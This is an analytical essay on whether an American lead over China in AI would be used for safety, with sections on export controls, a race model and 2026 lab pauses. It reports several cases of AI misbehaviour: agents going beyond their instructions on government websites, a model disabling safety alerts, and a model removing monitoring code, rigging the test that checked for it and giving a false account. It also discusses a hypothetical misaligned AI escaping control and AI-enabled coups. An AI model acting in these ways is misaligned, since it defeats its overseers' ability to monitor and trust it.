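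AI that replaced soldiers and officials would free an elected leader from depending on other people, just as it would a dictator. Fearon cites research by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on "AI-enabled coups", in which a company head, a head of state or a group of officers builds an AI workforce loyal, perhaps secretly, to one person. Congress and the courts could hardly resist a system strong enough to disarm China.

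Fearon turns this into an argument against racing. If AGI brings godlike powers, he writes, no accountability mechanism could be secure enough for people to trust "even one's own government or leaders with them". America can live with coming second if the powers are much weaker. Aschenbrenner could reply that an American government is still more likely to restrain itself than a Chinese one. That is a reason to prefer an American winner if there has to be one, but winning is much less attractive if safety depends on the government restraining itself.

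The AI itself might end up in charge. Rendall and colleagues observe that a decisive advantage could turn today's independent states into a hierarchy with one state at the top, and that an AI that escaped control might take the top position instead. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* supports this concern by arguing that an actor with less to lose needs a smaller lead to attack. A democracy would attack a nuclear power only if it was almost certain of suffering no catastrophic retaliation, because it cares about its cities. A dictatorship might accept greater losses, and a misaligned AI could restore itself from backup copies afterwards. The same lead would therefore give a democracy less freedom to act than it would give a dictatorship or a misaligned AI.

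The safeguards that Aschenbrenner and Amodei propose, such as the separation of powers, Senate confirmation and limits on autonomous weapons, are mostly rules for people. They would help most in the early years, when a leader who broke them would still need other people's cooperation. Allies would have leverage as long as America needed their chip factories.

A safeguard inside the AI could last longer. If developers trained the system to refuse unlawful orders, it might restrain a president even after it had replaced the soldiers who would once have refused. But independent outsiders would have to check that the training had worked and that nobody had added a hidden loyalty. They would need close access to a secret project whose lead depends on letting as few people as possible near it.

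## Is China racing to superintelligence?

The lead argument holds only if a rival is close behind and trying to win. People who think China is that rival usually point to its very good models, while those who doubt it point to its government's plans, which are mostly about putting AI to work in factories and offices. Both can be right, because they are addressing different questions. Four are easy to confuse: how capable Chinese models are, what the companies that build them want, what the Chinese state wants, and what the state could do if it changed its mind.

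### The gap in months

Every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, according to Epoch AI's index of overall capability. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026, CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models.

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. It placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in one popular chatbot ranking. Axios's *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's assumed lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, disagreed. He thought China was six to eight months behind overall, and he cited the joint British and American tests in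 NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) as evidence that K3 was closer to six months behind at hacking.

The choice of test explains a lot of this disagreement. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated that Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but about five months behind on Epoch AI's. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and a lab can train for those. Epoch AI instead estimates one capability score, *C*, for each model and a difficulty, *D*, for each benchmark. The model's expected score on that benchmark is then

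1 / (1 + exp(−*s*(*C* − *D*))),

where *s* is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A strong result on an easy test therefore adds little to a model's rating. Kimi K3 was at the frontier in some kinds of programming, but on Epoch AI's hardest mathematics problems it did worse than an OpenAI model that was seven months old.

Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7% gap, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index. Financial analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence measured 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A lead matters for safety because it gives the leader time, and a difference in scores doesn't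 convert into time. Strong models bunch together near the top of a test, so 3% could be a few weeks of progress or most of a year's.

Even a gap in months is ambiguous. Suppose the best American model is *Δ* points ahead, American models gain *a* points a month, and Chinese models gain *c*. Chinese models are then where American ones were *Δ*/*a* months ago, but they will need *Δ*/*c* months to reach the current American level. A country considering a pause needs to know *Δ*/*c*, which is larger than *Δ*/*a* if Chinese models improve more slowly. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would match Claude Mythos Preview in late December 2026, about eight and a half months after Anthropic announced it, even though Kimi K3 was only about five months behind by the usual backward-looking measure. Moonshot reached roughly Mythos Preview's level in hacking a little sooner, with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

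All of these figures compare models that outsiders can test. scaling01 suspected that American labs were holding back their strongest systems in July, which would mean the real gap was larger. A gap of four to eight months between released models seems a fair estimate for the second half of 2026. Only the upper part of that range would cover the six-month pause in Aschenbrenner's example, and even eight months is far short of the two years he wants.

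### Companies that want AGI

The leaders of several Chinese companies say openly that they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal, and that the American ban on advanced chips was holding it back, not a lack of money. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said that AGI was a certainty but only a starting point, and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence that could improve itself. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

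So at least some people in China are trying to build superintelligence. But these statements deserve the same suspicion as Altman's. Alibaba rents out computing power, so when its chief executive predicts superintelligence, he is also predicting a lot of demand for what Alibaba sells. Talk of AGI also helps to attract researchers and investors.

Chinese companies also have much less to spend. The Stanford report put private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global. Alibaba's promised spending averages less than $18 billion a year.

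### What the Chinese state wants

China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 comes from a 2017 plan by the State Council, the country's cabinet. The plan also aimed to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020 and to make major breakthroughs by 2025. It treated AI as an industry and a field of research.

The government's more recent AI+ Initiative is about adoption. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for raising the use of AI agents and AI-enabled devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government can meet these targets with six-month-old models, as long as the models are cheap and reliable.

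Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing to AGI. They found that most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods were probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and the two researchers saw no sign of major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project. The leaders mainly wanted AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports.

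Some evidence suggests that China is pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to "general artificial intelligence". The Chinese phrase is the usual translation of AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI such as chatbots. The state also supports the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose director, Zhu Songchun, proposed in 2023 that China pursue AGI as seriously as it had once pursued nuclear weapons and satellites. China's leaders therefore had a proposal for a national AGI project before they announced AI+ in March 2024, but as far as outsiders can tell, they chose to prioritize AI adoption.

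Xi Jinping's remarks fit this. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he called for AI development to focus strongly on applications and for China to become self-reliant in chips and software. He also said AI brought unprecedented risks, and asked for systems to monitor them and respond to emergencies.

Anthropic takes a darker view of the government's aims. It points to the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has put into AI and chips, and to military strategists who hope "intelligentized" forces will let China overtake the United States. The Chinese military has bought commercial AI, including DeepSeek models, to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles. This is good evidence that China wants military power from AI, but weaker evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence first, since armed forces everywhere buy useful technology.

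China's policy on open weights also suggests that the state is not racing. The government has encouraged companies to publish their models, and Moonshot published the weights of its best ones in July and November 2026. A government that expected superintelligence to decide who dominates the world would probably not let its leading labs give their work to the Americans. Anthropic noted in May that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping more of their best models private. If Beijing ordered all of them to do so, that would be a warning sign, but a company may also keep its models private just to make money.

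The largest weakness in the argument that China isn't racing to superintelligence is that it is out of date. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote before Mythos Preview came out. Afterward, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst said that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. Beijing may have changed its plans since then without announcing it. But a secret project would still need a very large number of chips, and China doesn't have many to spare. In July, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to Kimi K3 because it was short of computing power (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

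### Aschenbrenner's forecast, two years on

In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected China to compete by making its own chips, building more electricity capacity than America, and stealing American algorithms or weights. He was partly right about each, but China stayed close to the frontier mainly in ways he didn't emphasise.

His forecast about chips has held up worst so far. China had shown that it could make 7-nanometre chips, the generation of Nvidia's A100, and in Situational Awareness he saw "a very reasonable chance" that it would make them at large scale within a few years. He acknowledged that how many it could make was a critical open question. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans in which Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. China can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light,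 and it struggles to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

Anthropic has an interest in this question, and the estimate relies on product plans rather than production figures. A falling share also doesn't mean that Huawei is shrinking. If Nvidia's output tripled in 2027, Huawei's would have to grow by half to end up at 2%. But Chinese companies smuggle American chips or rent them abroad, which supports the general picture, because they wouldn't do this if they could get enough good chips at home.

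Aschenbrenner was right that China builds power plants much faster than the United States. By official figures, it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about a third of total US capacity, though much of this was solar and wind, which don't run all the time. But chips have limited China more than power has, the opposite of what he expected for the largest training clusters. Anthropic lists cheap and abundant energy among China's strengths and compute as its main weakness. The forecast could still come true if China gets enough chips, since it would have the electricity to run them.

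He also expected China to get American labs' breakthroughs, and perhaps their model weights, through leaks and theft. Chinese companies have taken a lot from American labs, but the best-documented method is distillation, which doesn't require spies or break-ins. According to McGuire, the White House accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from American labs. It did not accuse Moonshot of stealing weights.

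This difference matters for the lead argument because stolen weights would let China catch up overnight, while distillation gives a company only part of what it needs. McGuire stresses that the company still has to do the rest of the training on its own chips.

### What the chip rules have done

For years, American export controls covered the sale of advanced chips but not their use over the internet. A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in Malaysia or Thailand. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia.

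The US Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres need a licence to provide "significant" computing power from advanced American chips to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except in some sales to American companies. Officials said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that they wanted controls on remote access to match those on physical shipments.

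Early signs suggest this will hurt Chinese labs. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites anonymous sources who say Moonshot expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.AI, another leading Chinese lab, had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. It fell behind schedule partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, and the new rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later.

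If Moonshot's longer interval between releases meant that all Chinese progress fell to half speed while America continued at full speed, a six-month American lead would grow to 12 months within a year, the low end of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. But a company that releases models half as often may improve each one by more, and Moonshot may not lose all of its access. Chinese labs could also adapt by designing more efficient models. Three days before the report appeared, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and claimed that a new design let it match models about three or four times its size.

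Critics think this kind of adaptation will defeat export controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He argued that they had given Chinese chipmakers a protected market and more government support, and had taken customers away from American companies. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, but his economic point is sensible. Chinese buyers who can't get Nvidia chips have to buy Huawei's, and the income pays for better ones.

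Anthropic replies that China was trying to become self-sufficient anyway. China launched its national chip investment fund and its Made in China 2025 industrial plan years before the controls. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company told an interviewer that access to the restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect, and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's own chip industry. McGuire adds that China has become more reliant on US technology, because Kimi K3 is so large that it has to run on advanced chips in the cloud, nearly all of them American.

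On the evidence up to December 2026, the controls probably slowed China. Chinese developers say their main problem is a shortage of compute, and the new rule seems to have changed their schedules within weeks. But the controls could slow China in this decade and still leave it with a stronger chip industry in the next. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028, as Aschenbrenner now does, can mostly ignore what Huawei might make in 2036, but someone who expects it in 20 years should worry that America is using up its leverage early.

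### How much of China's progress is its own

A leader that wants to slow down also needs to know whether the follower would slow down with it. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate the capabilities that China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from America through distillation, smuggled chips, spying and the use of American models in research. They argue that the important question is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down.

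In the notation of the section on Amodei, *u* and *c* are the speeds of American and Chinese progress as fractions of full American speed. Suppose that

*c* = *h* + *ku*,

where *h* is the progress China would make alone and *k* is how much it gains from American progress. Take *h* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.4, which are invented figures. China then keeps pace while America runs at full speed. If America halves its speed, China slows to 0.8, and a six-month American lead lasts 20 months. It would last only 12 if all of China's progress were its own.

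Better defences against distillation lower *k*, which slows China while America is moving quickly and gives America a longer lead. But they also make China less dependent on American progress, so if America used that lead to slow down, China would slow down less in response.

### Would a Chinese developer be less careful?

People who make the lead argument often assume that a Chinese lab would build superintelligence less safely than an American one. Chinese labs publish less about safety. Anthropic also says that, as of 2025, none of the 13 leading Chinese labs had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about such weapons far more often than American frontier models did. scaling01 thinks that American labs test their models much more thoroughly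 before release, which could make the true gap between American and Chinese models about a month larger than it looks.

The sources blamed Z.AI's delay on distillation safeguards and a shortage of chips, and did not mention safety tests. In the same month, Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks so that people could examine its existing models first.

China regulates AI more strictly than its companies' habits would suggest. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers a public chatbot that could influence opinion. American companies need no equivalent federal licence. But Chinese regulators mainly check for content that the Communist Party forbids, and the rules exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public. They probably wouldn't cover an AI that a lab used internally to build its successor,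 which is how recursive self-improvement would happen.

Chinese officials have discussed the risk that people could lose control of AI. A voluntary national safety framework from September 2024 includes this possibility. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe plans for an "AI security oversight system" and work since 2023 on a general AI law. They also describe a Chinese association, modelled on other countries' AI safety institutes, that experts launched with government support in February 2025. That July, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for AI governance that called for global cooperation to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. In September 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents.

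Little of this shows how a Chinese lab would behave with a system it couldn't safely handle. The worst publicly known escapes of 2026 happened at American companies, but those companies had more capable agents and disclosed their failures, so their record doesn't prove that Chinese labs are safer. The evidence suggests that Chinese labs take fewer precautions against misuse. Because they also test less, it is plausible that they would be more likely to lose control of a superintelligence, but nobody has shown this.

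The Chinese government would at least find it easier to stop a lab that frightened it. In November 2020 it halted the share listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. The listing would have been the largest in the world. If China's leaders took loss of control seriously, they could shut down a training run just as abruptly, without waiting for a legislature or a court.

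### If Beijing changed its mind

The same power would let the government start a race. Aschenbrenner claimed that China would make an all-out effort later, not that it was already making one in 2024. He compared China to Google, which looked far behind when ChatGPT came out but was competing seriously within about a year and a half. Evidence that China isn't making an all-out effort today doesn't refute his prediction, because its intentions can change in a week.

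Chip factories take years to build, so China's capabilities would change more slowly. Anthropic cites an estimate that America could have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry if America tightened its export controls. If five American companies divided that compute equally, each would have 2.2 times as much as a single Chinese project that took over every chip in the country. The Chinese project would be at a serious disadvantage, but a much smaller one than the ratio of 11 suggests. Stealing model weights could reduce that disadvantage faster than building chip factories.

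Outsiders would probably notice some of the preparations. Chinese companies would have to give up chips they now use to serve customers, leading researchers might stop publishing, and the state would have little reason to let anyone release model weights. None of these signs would be conclusive, and theft might not leave any.

China is close enough behind America that America can't assume it has years to spare, and some Chinese companies want superintelligence. But there is no good public evidence that the Chinese state has made reaching it first a national goal, so politicians who say that China is racing to superintelligence are stating a possibility as a fact. That possibility justifies protecting model weights and monitoring where China's chips go, because both are useful whatever Beijing intends. It is a much weaker reason for America to cut its safety work now, because America would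 be accepting the dangers of a race before anyone knew whether China had entered it.

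## Would a lead be spent on safety?

Judging by the models that companies had released, America was four to eight months ahead of China in the second half of 2026. That lead reduces the danger only if somebody uses it to slow down, and Aschenbrenner's plan depends on America using part of it this way. Unlike the premises about China, this premise is mostly about what American companies and officials would do.

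### How much safety a lead can buy

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams that can get ahead by skimping on precautions. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of

*c* − *s*

builds AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

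A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let *D* be the leader's advantage in capability. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *D*, so its chance of success would be slightly less than that. If the follower stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. Overtaking is therefore the better choice when

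*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*),

which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can take precautions up to *D*/*e* before it tempts the follower to gamble. If *D*/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can afford to be completely safe.

| Capability lead, *D* | Enmity, *e* | Most safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

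Doubling the lead therefore helps exactly as much as halving the enmity. This supports Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who say a longer lead leaves more room for caution. It also supports their critics, because better relations with China would leave the same room for caution without anyone having to build faster.

A longer lead and a less hostile rival aren't quite interchangeable. A leader that is 0.4 ahead can choose any safety level below 0.4 and still win, even if the follower drops every precaution. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a less hostile rival can be sure of winning only if it keeps its safety level below 0.2. To go up to 0.4, it has to trust the follower to prefer second place to the risk of cutting precautions. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this difference, but it follows from the rules of their model, and it gives someone who distrusts China a reason to prefer the longer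 lead.

Measures that lengthen a lead may also make the rival more hostile. Suppose export controls raise *D* from 0.2 to 0.3 and *e* from 0.5 to 1. The highest level of safety the leader can sustain then falls from 0.4 to 0.3, even though its lead is 50% longer. The model treats *D* and *e* as independent, so it can't show how likely this is.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. If two teams have maximum enmity and their capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% when they can see each other's capabilities and 50% when neither knows any capabilities, including its own. A team that sees a competitor close behind knows that it could lose the race by being careful. This result counts against Kreps's hope that a race would be safer if both sides could watch each other's progress, although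 Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that teams make a single choice and know exactly how much safety each precaution adds. Nobody can convert its capability lead of 0.2 into months. The model also caps enmity at 1, which excludes people who would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory.

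A more serious limitation is that the leader in the model skimps on safety only because somebody might overtake it. It gains nothing by finishing early, so it uses as much of its lead for safety as the follower allows. A real company has customers who may leave and investors who want growth, and a real government may want the military benefits as soon as possible. The model is useful for working out how cautious a willing leader can be, but it assumes that the leader is willing.

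### What safety rules cost

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety reduces capability by the same amount. Real precautions vary widely in how much they reduce it, and many reduce it only a little. In late 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander tried to quantify this in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimated that America had about ten times as much compute as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years.

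He then estimated the cost of complying with the main AI safety bills of the time, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They mostly require the largest AI companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help to cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already did similar tests on budgets that he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same, and assumed that training a model like GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion. On those figures, compliance would add about 0.1% to the cost of training.

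People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested that the total would add 1% to training costs. He added another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expected to be demanded next. If training costs 2% more, an American model that would have been ten times the size of China's best would instead be about 9.8 times the size.

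His figures can be turned into time. If a tenfold advantage is worth *T* months, and every further tenfold would add the same again, then an advantage of *r* times is worth

*T* × log₁₀ *r*.

If *T* is between 12 and 24 months, a fall in America's compute advantage from 10-fold to 9.8-fold shortens its lead by three to six days. Alexander compares this with selling advanced chips to China, citing an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that one such proposal would have cut that advantage to about twofold. By the same formula, that would shorten the lead by about eight to 17 months.

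His conversion of compute into time looks generous now, because the gap between released models in 2026 was less than a year. But a smaller *T* also shortens the delay the rules would cause. He worries more that he underestimated how much the rules would add to training costs. He imagines ten rules that each add 10%. Training would then cost twice as much, and America would lose roughly four to seven months, which could decide a close race.

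Some rules might even lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their model weights, and that protection also keeps out Chinese spies. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Alexander also argues that modest rules now could prevent a small AI disaster that would provoke much harsher rules, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did for aviation.

The strongest complaint about safety rules is usually that they cause delay. David Sacks has accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. Kahn (2026) replied in Fortune that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. They do, but most of them aren't trying to stay a few months ahead of a rival. A three-month approval process would use up half of a six-month lead, even if it cost little money, unless the company could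 keep working on its next model in the meantime.

Alexander's calculation answers the claim that any safety rule would let China win the race, and Mowshowitz agrees that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But the rules Alexander considered impose little burden because they don't require anyone to stop, at least unless a test goes badly. Aschenbrenner's six-month pause would use up six months of the lead. A company that accepts testing and reporting hasn't shown that it would accept a pause.

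### Pauses and delays in 2026

The leading companies did give up some time in 2026. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in three months. Kahn noted that it paused for two weeks and tightened its security after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety.

OpenAI announced the second pause in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data but collected only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume training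 "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again in future.

On 28 September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

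These decisions are evidence of restraint, because OpenAI made them with American competitors close behind and no law requiring them. But both training pauses followed alarming incidents, which suggests that OpenAI will stop for a while after its own systems cause alarm. Aschenbrenner's argument requires the leading developer to do something much harder, which is to stop for months when the evidence is ambiguous.

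The pauses also left some of the problems unsolved. On 3 October an OpenAI model was helping a researcher fix an internal testing process. It took an instruction not to send Slack messages as permission to turn off safety alerts, according to Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026). Three days later another model removed monitoring code, changed the test that checked for it, and then gave a false account of what it had done. OpenAI said it had no satisfactory explanation yet.

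Anthropic's delay is closer to what the lead argument requires, because no incident prompted it. The company put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said it would use the time to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior capabilities staff.

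Moving those people may matter more than the six weeks. It slows capabilities work and speeds up alignment work, much like Aschenbrenner's proposal to shift compute from one to the other.

Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Constantin adds that the pause has already delayed some launches and will last until Anthropic's tools for detecting misuse improve. This costs Anthropic sales and protects the public from misuse. But a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, so holding back a release does little by itself to slow recursive self-improvement. The 14-day waiting rule addresses that use, but only for two weeks. Landymore reports that Amodei acknowledged this was much shorter than the 60 days he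 had called for.

A six-week delay is also small compared with the speed-up that came before it. In early November METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). If that pace held for a year and Anthropic lost six weeks of it completely, it would still make as much progress as it once made in 92 weeks. Anthropic would give up progress it could have made, but it would still be moving much faster than before.

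### A dropped promise and a remark to staff

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause regardless of what other companies did. Its earlier safety policy had required it to stop if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new policy calls for a delay only if Anthropic's leaders judge both that the company is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is material. The delay can end once the company is no longer ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could be less safe.

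This is Amodei's rule for democracies applied to a single company: slow down by as much as your lead and no more. The rule is consistent, and if Anthropic's competitors would take the same risks anyway, an unconditional pause might achieve little. But the earlier promise was valuable because it didn't depend on the company's view of its competitors. Under the new one, the people who would lose money from a pause decide whether its conditions are met. They can avoid pausing by concluding that the company isn't clearly ahead, which will often be true when the leading labs are only a few months apart.

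The Next Web describes the change as a weakening of the safety pledge to keep pace with competitors. It adds that Anthropic at first held back its strongest model for safety reasons, but brought out a version of that model just four days before it filed for its share listing. Anthropic may have finished its safeguards by then, so the timing doesn't prove that the share sale decided the release date. But a company about to sell shares has a reason to release a model, and the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' analysis has no such reason.

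In the second pacing essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes compel its choices in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

Altman has been more direct about the limits of his restraint. In September he told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down, preferably along with other labs, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. In October he talked to them about how the industry might develop AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. He favoured an international regulator, and also described a merger of the main labs. Both would need much coordination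 between companies or governments. According to Huxiu's account of The Information's report, he said that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for that coordination.

The remark comes from two unnamed people who knew what Altman had said, so the exact wording is uncertain. It also came within weeks of OpenAI's second pause. Altman may have meant that OpenAI would stop for a few weeks at a time but would not accept falling behind permanently. If so, his position is the lead argument applied to a company, and it has the same weakness, because a company that must stay ahead to be careful later can always say it isn't far enough ahead yet.

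Some people who worked on safety at these companies don't believe the promises. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both it and OpenAI of racing (The News International, 2026, *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?*). David Robinson, who led the transparency work of OpenAI's safety team, left soon afterwards and argued that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

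OpenAI also dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had improperly shared information with outside organisations. Some of their colleagues privately questioned the company's commitment to safety, according to 龙 in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*.

The resignations of Coxon and Robinson are modest evidence that their companies' caution in 2026 looked weaker from inside than in public announcements. Both saw how their companies made decisions, and neither had an obvious financial reason to leave. The evidence is only modest because people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, and hundreds of others who worry about AI stayed.

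### A country's lead and a company's lead

Huxiu paraphrased Altman as saying that OpenAI must not fall behind "companies such as Anthropic". Anthropic is based in the same city as OpenAI, and if it won the race, superintelligence would not go to a dictatorship. America may be months ahead of China, but much of the pressure on American AI companies comes from their American rivals.

Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of the next one and six months ahead of China. If it pauses alone for three months, it loses first place after two, and the country doesn't slow down much because the second company keeps going. If all the American companies paused together, they could wait six months before China drew level. Using the last four of those months requires either an agreement among the companies or a government that can bind them all.

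In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety likewise depends on the gap to its nearest competitor, whatever that competitor's nationality. Suppose the best American lab is 0.4 ahead of the best Chinese lab in capability but only 0.1 ahead of the next American one. If enmity between all the labs is 1, the leader can go no higher than a safety level of 0.1 without risking defeat, and the rest of its lead over the Chinese lab adds nothing to safety.

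The leader's lead also tends to shrink as more teams compete. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average lead over the second-place team is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. When enmity is at its maximum and capabilities are known, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. Aschenbrenner's government-led Project would have a similar effect, though a merged lab would also concentrate power.

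Companies could solve part of the problem without merging if they minded losing to each other less. If the enmity between the American labs were only 0.25, a lead of 0.1 over the nearest rival would allow a safety level of 0.4, as much as the lead over China allows. Someone who really wants to win in order to keep superintelligence from dictators should find it fairly easy to come second to another American company. That the labs compete so hard suggests that money, pride and distrust of each other's methods also drive them.

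Amodei's answer to this competition is the Race to the Top, in which companies copy each other's good practices. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This seems believable for practices like admitting outside evaluators, which OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to on the same day. It is less promising for long delays, because a competitor gains from another company's delay only if it doesn't delay too. Constantin reported that, the day before Anthropic announced a delay, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

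A formal agreement to slow down might break antitrust law, as Free Press Journal notes. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. According to Huxiu, it would support evaluators working inside the companies and help set up incident reporting. The companies were still arguing in October about whether the body should test models itself. None of its planned tasks would make anyone slow down.

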